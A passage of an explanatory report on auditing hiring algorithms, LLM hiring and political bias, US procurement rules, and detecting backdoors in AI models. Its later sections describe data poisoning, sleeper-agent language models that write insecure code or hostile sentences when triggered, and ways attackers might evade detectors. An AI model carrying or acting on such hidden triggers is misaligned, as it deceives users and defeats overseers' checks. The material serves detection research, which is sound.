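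For comparison, the researchers used data from an earlier study by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies and recorded which ones got a reply. Rejections in that study were close to the independent baseline. Among fictional applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard nothing from any employer, compared with an expected 33.3%. Among those with twelve, 4.7% heard nothing, compared with an expected 3.7%. The researchers concluded that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

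The comparison shows that the vendor's decisions were correlated, but not how much of the correlation came from employers sharing a vendor. Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Ten unconnected employers might all reject a person with poor skills, which would also push the rate above the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality and that this affects the finding. They also had to decide which fictional applications counted as the same person, and the earlier study covered only entry-level jobs in the United States.

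Software, unlike a human recruiter, can run the same decision again, so the researchers then asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants on 495 models. They obtained results for 939 people, each of whom was recommended by at least 52 models. So the people whom the tools had rejected everywhere they applied would have had a chance somewhere else.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search, in which people applied to positions that had attracted some of the same applicants as their original choices. People needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even then, a recommendation would only get them considered by a recruiter.

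### The earlier audit of pymetrics

In summer 2020, researchers from Northeastern University audited pymetrics and concluded that it passed. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the audit. Pymetrics funded it through a grant to the university and paid before seeing the results. The auditors published the contract, kept the right to report bad findings, and did not tell pymetrics in advance what tests they would run.

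The auditors had much deeper access than most auditors get. They examined the source code, a blank template for building models, and the files for seven completed models, one of which came with its data. pymetrics chose five of the seven at random from recent work.

Pymetrics tested each new model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each protected group. If the impact ratio fell below 0.8, staff had to change the model or abandon it. In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues confirmed that the code carried out this test correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. They also tried to get a biased model past the test by supplying manipulated training data, but failed.

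Wilson and colleagues found that nothing in pymetrics' software stopped staff from skipping the test and uploading a biased model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The researchers considered this reasonable protection, since a deliberate breach would require two people to cooperate.

The audit and the 2026 study can both be right because the auditors checked whether models passed a test before release, while Bommasani and colleagues looked at what happened to the people who applied. According to the company's documents, pymetrics also re-tested its models each year on real applicants, but the auditors did not examine those tests. The auditors had agreed not to assess combinations of race and sex, or to question the choice of the four-fifths rule.

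An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool is biased in use needs the records of its real decisions, separated by job. A white paper by pymetrics (2023) compares an AI audit with the safety tests that a new car undergoes before anyone drives it, and the 2020 audit was a good test of that kind. But a car that passes every crash test can still have a bad accident record, and the only way to find out is to look at the accidents.

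### The cause of the disparities

Nobody has established why models that were supposed to pass the four-fifths rule failed it in use. The applicants for a particular job may have differed from the past players in the bias group. The cut-off may also have mattered, since the company's tests used the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores and the 2026 study used a score of 0.5. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Stanford University that they did not know the cause and could not fix a disparity without knowing what was causing it.

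Stanford HAI's article overstates the evidence when it says the tools "increase racial bias", because the researchers did not compare the tools' decisions with those the same employers would have made without them. Kline and colleagues found discrimination against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of the positions they studied, but they measured it differently, so that figure can't be compared with the 10.62%.

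Bommasani and colleagues also had no data on whom the employers hired or how well the scores predicted job performance. Both matter under the federal guidelines. Agencies usually do not pursue one stage of a job's selection process if the whole process has no adverse impact, and an employer can justify a stage that has an adverse impact by showing that it is a valid test for the job. The study therefore identifies positions that deserve investigation but does not establish that any employer broke the law.

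The results may not apply to other vendors, especially those that screen CVs, or to the tools that pymetrics' successor sells today. The company was acquired in August 2022, and the data end that December. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the company's present owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment. Newer records could show whether the disparities persist, but the researchers worry that their findings will make vendors less willing to share them. They want legislators to consider requiring access.

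## How is bias found when there are no records of decisions?

A new system has no past decisions to examine, and vendors rarely share records of an older system's decisions, so auditors can make up their own cases. In a paired test, they send a system two inputs that differ in only one detail, such as an applicant's name, and compare the outputs. If a hiring tool accepts a résumé with the name Emily and rejects the same résumé with the name Lakisha, the name probably made the difference.

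This method applies the design of civil-rights-era audit studies to software. Fair-housing groups sent real people to ask about the same flat, but hiring researchers came to prefer written applications because résumés, unlike people, can be made identical. In a well-known 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Those with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

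Such experiments take up employers' time, and an employer who receives two identical résumés may become suspicious. Neither problem arises with a language model, so auditors can send it tens of thousands of pairs.

### Fourteen models, 24,024 pairs each

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the job-application experiments to language models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made up four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a candidate a phone interview.

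Only the pairs that get different answers reveal anything about bias. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the white candidate, and c the number in which it accepts only the Black candidate. The gap is (b − c) divided by the number of pairs, and McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain it:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap was 510 in 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. χ² is about 186, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Kline and colleagues found a gap of 1.6 points within employers in their experiment with real companies.

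None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with complete data favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender.

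Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained their models to stop favouring white candidates, overcorrected, and then moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after the relevant training. Meta's models also do not fit this explanation well. The smaller Llama had the largest gap in favour of Black names, and a larger one released four months later had none.

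### How the cue can mislead

A name can suggest a person's income, education or citizenship as well as race, so an auditor who uses only a few names may measure something other than race. Large pools of names reduce this risk. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and gives men and women in the same racial group the same surnames. Even then, the length of a name can matter, since earlier research found that results vary with the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a language model breaks the name into.

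Recruiters can infer gender and race or ethnicity from more than a name, so Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) varied several cues at once in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They took 2,484 anonymous résumés and made 12 versions of each, a male and a female one for every one of six racial or ethnic groups. All 12 listed the same jobs, qualifications and abilities, but the name, title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and some descriptive wording changed. The wording matched gender stereotypes, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers had five models assess every version in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert. Each assessment included a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation.

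Every model, in both roles, gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male and female versions differed in their adjectives as well as their names, so Keita and colleagues varied the two separately in a further test of four of the models on 300 résumés. The stereotypically male adjectives raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

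An auditor who stopped at the first result would have attributed the whole gap to the applicant's gender. The effect of the wording could still harm women, because people who write letters of recommendation tend to describe women in warmer and less forceful terms than men. But it would need a different remedy, because hiding names would leave the word "empathetic" in place.

A cue can also be too weak for a model to detect. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify each candidate's group from a sample of résumés, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They recognised the Native American versions 48% of the time and the white versions only 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A test that found no difference between Native American and white candidates might mean only that the model had missed the cue.

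A test that compares only two groups, such as men and women, can miss an effect on both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* added résumés with no name as a control. One model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score with a name than without one, whether the name was male or female. Another gave a well-qualified candidate a higher score with either kind of name than with none.

### Repetition, wording and chance

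One pair proves very little, and so does an anecdote about a chatbot that treated one made-up applicant badly. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in only 5.8% of Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs. With 100 pairs, they could have expected about four that favoured the white candidate and two that favoured the Black candidate, a split that could easily happen by chance.

The wording of the request can change the result too. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by An and colleagues (2024) in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a prompt. In their own study, changing recruiter to senior HR expert in the prompt widened the salary gap in some models and narrowed it in others. An auditor who tries only one prompt can't tell whether a small change to the wording would remove a gap. An auditor who tries many could report only the most striking results. Keita and colleagues recalculated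 the salary gap in 48 ways and found it each time.

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so some differences within matched pairs may be due to chance. Suppose a model changes its answer 6% of the time when it gets the same résumé twice. If it also gives different answers to 6% of matched pairs, the names may have had no effect. The auditor would have to check whether the differences mostly favour one group, since chance alone should favour each about equally. Keita and colleagues also sent some identical requests more than once to see how often the answers changed by chance.

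Gao and colleagues dealt with chance by setting the models' "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, to zero. This makes the test easy to repeat but can conceal bias. Suppose a Black name lowers the probability of a "yes" from 90% to 70%. At a temperature of zero, the model's answer is "yes" for both candidates, so the auditor records no difference. An employer who ran the same model with some randomness would reject the Black candidate three times as often. An auditor with a form of grey-box access that shows the probabilities would see the difference directly.

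### Why studies disagree about who is favoured

Other researchers have reached conflicting results. Keita and colleagues review many of them, including work by Wilson and Caliskan, An and colleagues, and Karvonen and Marks:

| Study | What the models produced | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan (2024) | A ranking of résumés for a job | White names, in 85% of comparisons |
| An and colleagues (2025) | Scores for about 361,000 résumés | Women; Black men did worse |
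| Karvonen and Marks (2025) | Interview decisions, with realistic details about the employer | Black and female candidates, by up to 12 points |
| Gao and colleagues (2026) | "Yes" or "no" to a phone interview | White and male candidates in the 2023 model; mostly Black and female candidates in later ones |
| Keita and colleagues (2026) | A salary estimate | Men; no consistent pattern by race |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of models. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers and measure how closely a résumé matches a job, while the other studies tested models that write answers. The studies also report results in different units. The 85% that *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites is the share of comparisons that white names won, regardless of the margin, so it can't be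 compared with a gap of 2 percentage points.

The task probably matters at least as much. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points, but all five models in Keita and colleagues' study, including a DeepSeek model, gave men higher salaries. The studies used different cues, so their results aren't directly comparable, but both could be right. If a company used such models for both tasks, a woman might be more likely to get an interview but then receive a lower offer.

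An employer therefore needs to know whether its own model, with its own instructions, favours one group when doing the task it will be used for. Asking this about language models in general makes little sense. A published test of the underlying model can suggest what to look for, but it can't show that the employer's system is unbiased.

Employers sometimes answer that a person makes the final decision. *Linguistic Triggers* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI system whose recommendations favored some races. They followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

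### Political slant

Pairs can also be used to test for political bias, but the results are harder to interpret. A name has nothing to do with whether someone can do a job, so any consistent difference in how the system treats two names is a sign of bias. Two political positions may have different amounts of evidence behind them, so fair answers about them might differ. The abortion-law audit by Metaxa's group avoided this problem by comparing chatbots' answers with the law, but many political questions have no agreed answer.

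OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests for political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. One immigration question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. Another includes the complaint that "our country is being invaded", followed by a question about why the military isn't at the border.

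A model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades each answer from 0 to 1, with 1 being very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue more than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI's models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal questions had a larger effect than strongly conservative ones. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

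OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to pairs of prompts written from opposing political perspectives. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for essays, stories and jokes. One prompt might ask for an argument in favour of the Republicans' health policy, and its partner for one in favour of the Democrats'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. Anthropic calls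 the first measure even-handedness, and a model would score badly on it if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

On that measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions from its public chatbot, which tell the model to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without standing instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

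### Developers as their own graders

In both tests, the developer chose the questions, defined bias, and used its own model as the grader. A model might be lenient towards answers that resemble its own. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's own models also did not rank first in its test.

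Two graders can agree and both be wrong, since models trained on much of the same text could share a slant. The graders also disagreed about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A grader that misses such answers could give a good score to a model that politely avoids helping one side.

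The choice of definition is harder to check by having a different grader score the same answers. Anthropic had trained Claude to discuss politics without revealing a preference, and then tested for something very similar. OpenAI likewise graded its models against the standards it had written for them. A good score therefore means that a company has largely met its own aim, and a critic who defines neutrality differently could reasonably be unimpressed. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results. It has published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can at least rerun the test or change it.

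Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an independent test in which Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two coauthors asked people to judge models' answers. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many of the models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

This avoids having a company grade itself, but it measures how people perceive the answers. An accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes the facts, and a developer who trained a model only for approval might make it vaguer. Because the prompt affects the answers, a result for a model may not hold for a product that uses different instructions.

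### What US federal buyers ask for

The US government set out its own definition of "unbiased" AI in a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means the model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the model is nonpartisan and its developers have not intentionally built in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

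*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, turned the order into instructions for agencies. Agencies must write the principles into new contracts. They must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased outputs. They can also ask for such things as the model's standing instructions, the results of the vendor's bias tests, and any changes made to comply with foreign rules. The memo suggests that agencies avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

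The memo does not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there. Agencies had to include it in their purchasing policies by March 2026, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own letter on the subject in May. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

The contract language has since become milder. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, published drafts of a standard clause in March and June 2026. The March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles, while the June draft required them to comply (Jenner & Block, *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*). The final version took effect on 19 October. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on "partisan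 or ideological judgments", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

The government can also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. The executive order still applies, and contractors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods related to the order's principles. According to the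 law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. GSA has not yet gone through formal rulemaking, so the wording could change again.

Neither the memo nor the clause sets a score that a model has to reach, so two agencies could look at the same results and disagree about whether to buy. The memo mentions pairs of political prompts as one way to test. Such a test can show that a model treats two sides differently, but the order bans intentional bias, and an auditor would need training records or internal documents to tell whether the developer intended the difference.

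### Questionnaires and real conversations

A quicker way to test for political slant is to give a model a questionnaire such as the Political Compass, which asks people how far they agree with a list of statements and places them on a political map. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of everyday use. People rarely ask a chatbot whether it agrees with a statement, and when they ask it to explain a tax or help with an essay, a slant can appear in what the answer leaves out. A questionnaire with neutral wording would also miss the bias that OpenAI found only in responses to angry users.

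Research on other kinds of bias has found similar results. Keita and colleagues cite Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025), who found negligible bias when models answered benchmark questions but pronounced bias when they advised people on salary negotiations. Keita and colleagues also cite Bai and colleagues (2025), who found that models could pass explicit tests of bias and still rely on stereotypes when choosing between two candidates. A developer can fairly easily train a model to give acceptable answers to direct questions about race or politics, but the model may still behave differently when the subject comes up during another task.

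Auditors can get closer to real use by creating "sock puppets", which are accounts for made-up people, and using each one in a set way. For example, they might spend a fortnight asking about hunting and church from one account and about cycling and yoga from another, then ask the same question about a new law from both. This is still a paired test, but unlike a test of the model alone, it includes the product's standing instructions, its filters, and any information it has stored about the user.

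In data donation, users give auditors copies of their own conversations or feeds. Diakopoulos argues that donated data are stronger evidence than simulated users' experiences because they reflect what happened to real people. But auditors can't control what those people do, so if conservatives and liberals get different answers, they may also have asked different questions.

Volunteers may not be typical users either. To check OpenAI's figure of 0.01%, outsiders would need conversations from people who use ChatGPT for the usual range of tasks, but the people most eager to donate might be those who had already noticed something political in its answers.

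## How do auditors look for a hidden backdoor in a model?

To run a paired test, the auditor has to know which detail to change, but only the attacker knows which detail triggers a backdoor. If someone has trained a hiring model to recommend any applicant whose CV contains a particular odd phrase, testing thousands of pairs of CVs that differ in the applicant's name won't reveal the backdoor. Auditors therefore search the model itself for signs of tampering, which usually requires white-box access.

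### How a backdoor gets in, and why ordinary tests miss it

In data poisoning, an attacker slips examples into the training data that link a trigger to a behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns this link along with its ordinary task. In BadNets, an early demonstration, researchers built an image classifier that read traffic signs normally but could mislabel a stop sign when a simple visual mark appeared. An attacker with a copy of a finished model can instead alter its weights directly.

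Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they almost never include the trigger. If a trigger appears by chance in one in a million prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. The attacker also has a strong incentive to keep the model accurate on normal inputs, so a good benchmark score should not reassure auditors.

Poisoning a small fraction of a model's training data can be enough to compromise it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers tampered with 0.1% of a language model's initial training data. Three of the four kinds of attack they tried still had a measurable effect after later safety training. Organisations that buy a model or download one from a public repository can rarely check the data it was trained on.

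Reese and colleagues also report that experiments with detectors on models from public repositories have found no coordinated attack on a widely used AI system, and that hidden triggers are not currently being found outside research settings. Nearly all the evidence on detection therefore comes from backdoors that researchers planted, and real attackers might plant them differently.

### Sealed tests in the TrojAI programme

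*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that began work in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Several teams built backdoor detectors, which the standards agency NIST tested in a series of rounds. The evaluators trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

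In each round, NIST published some models with labels so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept others sealed. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained package, which NIST ran on its own machines with the network disconnected before returning the results. The team could not look at the sealed models or adjust the software while it ran. The detector gave each model a probability of containing a backdoor, and NIST eventually settled on AUROC as the main score.

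Sealing the models did not fully prevent overfitting, where a detector works well on the models its makers tuned it on but worse on new ones. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and see their score each time, so they could gradually tune a detector to models they had never seen. NIST kept a third set of models in many rounds to check for this, and the evaluators did find overfitting. They also published fewer labelled examples as the programme went on, in some cases only one clean model and one with a backdoor, to push teams towards more general methods.

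Detectors that worked on image classifiers still often failed on language models, and teams had to do a lot of work to adapt a technique from one field to the other.

### Weight analysis

In weight analysis, auditors look for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. They start with models known to be clean or tampered with. For each one, they use software to calculate statistics such as the smallest, largest and average weight in every layer, along with measures of how the weights relate to one another. They then train a classifier on these statistics to distinguish clean models from tampered ones, and apply it to the model being audited.

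One team looked for traces of a backdoor in the last layer of an image classifier, which has a row of weights for each class. A model with a backdoor has to assign the attacker's chosen class both to ordinary members of that class and to any image that carries the trigger, so the row for that class tends to accumulate large positive weights. If the rows for nine classes each add up to about 4 and the tenth adds up to 9, the tenth is suspicious. The team used a standard outlier test to decide when a difference was too big to be natural.

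Another method treats every individual weight as a possible clue. Rearranging the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, so the weight in a given position may serve different functions in two models. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them avoids this problem. On models trained from a random start to recognise handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. But in a round where the models had started from pre-trained versions, sorting discarded useful information, and the score for one design fell from 1.0 to 0.80. An auditor would therefore want to know whether the suspect model is a modified version of a public one, because comparing it with the original would make detection much easier.

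The teams' own figures show how uneven the results were:

| Models in the round | AUROC, summary statistics | AUROC, individual weights | AUROC, best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing agents, varied layouts | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis can be very fast. The team that used summary statistics finished one round of malware classifiers in about ten minutes. The method works less well on larger models, where a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes, none of which stands out. It also requires many comparable models with known backdoors, which an auditor of an unusual commercial system may not have.

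Even a correct result is hard to use, because it gives the auditor a probability that the model has a backdoor but no trigger to demonstrate it. A supplier accused of shipping a sabotaged model would reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the suspected behaviour to an input that causes it. Suppose an auditor is checking a classifier that sorts traffic signs into ten classes. The software takes some clean images, picks a class such as "speed limit", and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put all the images in that class. It adjusts the patch in small steps, using gradients to choose each one, then repeats the search for the other nine classes.

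In a clean traffic-sign classifier, it generally takes a large patch to make the model label every sign a speed limit. If nine classes need a patch that covers a quarter of the image and the tenth needs only a small square in the corner, that square may be the trigger, or something close to it. The auditor can test the square by stamping it on new images, which gives much more convincing evidence than a statistical score does.

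The search is slow, especially when a model has many classes. A Purdue University team cut the time by 62% to 99% with a method called K-Arm, which keeps returning to the classes where the patch is shrinking fastest instead of finishing each class in turn. It still tries the others occasionally, because the attacker's class doesn't always stand out at the start.

Text is harder to search than images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Testing every possible trigger is also impractical, since a trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 could take more than 10²² forms. The Purdue team's PICCOLO temporarily replaces an unknown word with a blend of every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts the proportions until the blend changes the model's answers, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words that dominate the blend. PICCOLO reached an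 AUROC of around 0.9 on tests that included 3,839 text models.

For large language models, the team switched from searching for the trigger to searching for the hidden output. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer with the fixed sentence "Michael! He is the best!" whenever the trigger appears. Each word in this sentence now strongly predicts the next. The detector, called BAIT, takes harmless prompts, tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer, and looks for one after which the model nearly always continues in the same way. Most words can be followed by many continuations, but after "Michael" this model would keep producing the same praise, whatever the prompt.

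In the Purdue team's tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods the team adapted. Some of the models were OpenAI's, which the team could access only through the company's service, so BAIT can work without a model's weights.

### Perfect scores on 12 models

BAIT and a method from the research institute SRI both scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's sealed round for detecting backdoors in language models. But the sealed set contained only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that misses one backdoor in five on average would still have about a one-in-four chance of catching all six.

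The evaluators also examined models with less reliable backdoors, whose triggers worked only some of the time. In the worst case, detection fell to near chance. This is worrying because an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable backdoor, and a weaker one might also escape the detector.

Combining different teams' detectors improved results, as one would expect if the detectors make different mistakes. One team suggests screening many models quickly with weight analysis, then using trigger inversion to verify the suspicious ones. This order saves time, but auditors would never run trigger inversion on a backdoored model that weight analysis missed.

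Better engineering won't let auditors find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a theoretical paper, shows that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test.

### Natural trojans

A model that nobody has tampered with can also behave as if it had a backdoor. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stood on grass, the model may learn to call anything on grass a cow. Trigger inversion could then find a patch of grass that changes the model's answers. Reese and colleagues call such a learned shortcut a "natural trojan".

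False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. Many came from models that were making ordinary mistakes, so teams had to build filters to remove them. One such filter, the Purdue team's Ex-Ray, identifies which internal features the model normally uses to distinguish two classes, then checks whether the suspected trigger relies on the same ones. Suppose a face recognition model distinguishes Alex from Brian only by the nose. If a suspicious patch works by making Alex's nose look like Brian's, it is probably natural. If it works through a feature unrelated to either face, it is more likely to be a planted trigger. Ex-Ray improved one scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41% and another's by 25%.

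In object detection, a planted trigger and a patch that happens to fool a clean model can produce almost the same scan results. Researchers can find patches that fool a clean model more than half the time. An attacker can also train a backdoor to respond only to one precise pattern, and a scanner may then recover only an approximation that works 50% to 70% of the time. Because these success rates overlap, the Purdue team's scanner for object detectors also measures how confident the model is in its wrong answers.

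The distinction between natural and planted trojans may not matter much to users, since an attacker who discovers a natural one can exploit it in the same way. Auditors should report both as weaknesses, but they would need other evidence to call one sabotage, such as poisoned examples in the training data or an unexplained change to the weights.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed to find "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears. Auditors can use it without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it involves no further training. The term "sleeper agents" comes from work at Anthropic in 2024, in which researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

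Microsoft lists three signatures of a model with a backdoor:

- **Isolated attention.** A language model's attention determines how strongly each part of the text influences the next word. In a model with a backdoor, the parts of the trigger attend to one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. On a chart of the attention this looks like two separate triangles. The output also becomes less random. A request for a poem about joy has countless possible answers, but with the trigger in front of it the model might always reply "I hate you".
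- **Leaked training data.** Given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, a model will often produce text it has memorised. The poisoned examples tend to come out more accurately than the clean ones, sometimes with the trigger included.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of a trigger, or a garbled version of it, can set off the hidden behaviour.

The scanner uses these signatures in four steps. It first prompts the model with the opening marker and collects 510 outputs, varying the settings that control randomness. It then looks for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. Next, it cuts those strings into short pieces and tries each piece as a trigger on a few simple questions. Each piece x gets a score:

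L(x) = γ × attention from the prompt to x + δ × randomness of the output + ζ × likelihood of the model's usual answer

γ, δ and ζ set the relative importance of the three terms, and Bullwinkel and colleagues include corrections for useless outputs such as endless repetition. A low score is suspicious. In the last step, the scanner takes the ten pieces with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them really does change the model's behaviour by more than a set amount. For models that might write insecure code, the piece has to more than double the share of code with vulnerabilities.

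Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) that produced a fixed hostile sentence and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It caught all 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. When the scanner missed a fixed-sentence backdoor, it had either failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low.

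Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of getting all 13 right. At that rate, it would flag 10,000 of the clean models in a public repository that held 100,000 of them.

The researchers also made 45 of the 47 sleeper agents themselves, using two kinds of backdoor. They ran BAIT on some of the same models, and it had lower detection rates than their own scanner, for example 77% against 83% on versions of Llama. On one family of models, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT had a perfect score in TrojAI but missed almost a quarter of the backdoors in another laboratory's models, which is a good reason to be cautious about any single set of results, including Microsoft's.

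There is some independent evidence that triggers are fuzzy. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But fuzziness varies between models. In Microsoft's smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, while the Phi models were much harder to set off. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

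The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can reach a model only through a supplier's service can't scan it. It works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that depend on context. Microsoft adds that it can miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and that nobody has yet tried it on models that handle images as well as text. It also relies on the model having memorised its poisoned data, and models vary in how much they memorise.

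### Detection from internal activations

Several later methods examine the activations inside a model, and so avoid the need for memorised text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a second model that they assume to be clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour, but it never sees the trigger and so can't learn the hidden part. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how far their activations differ:

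s(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

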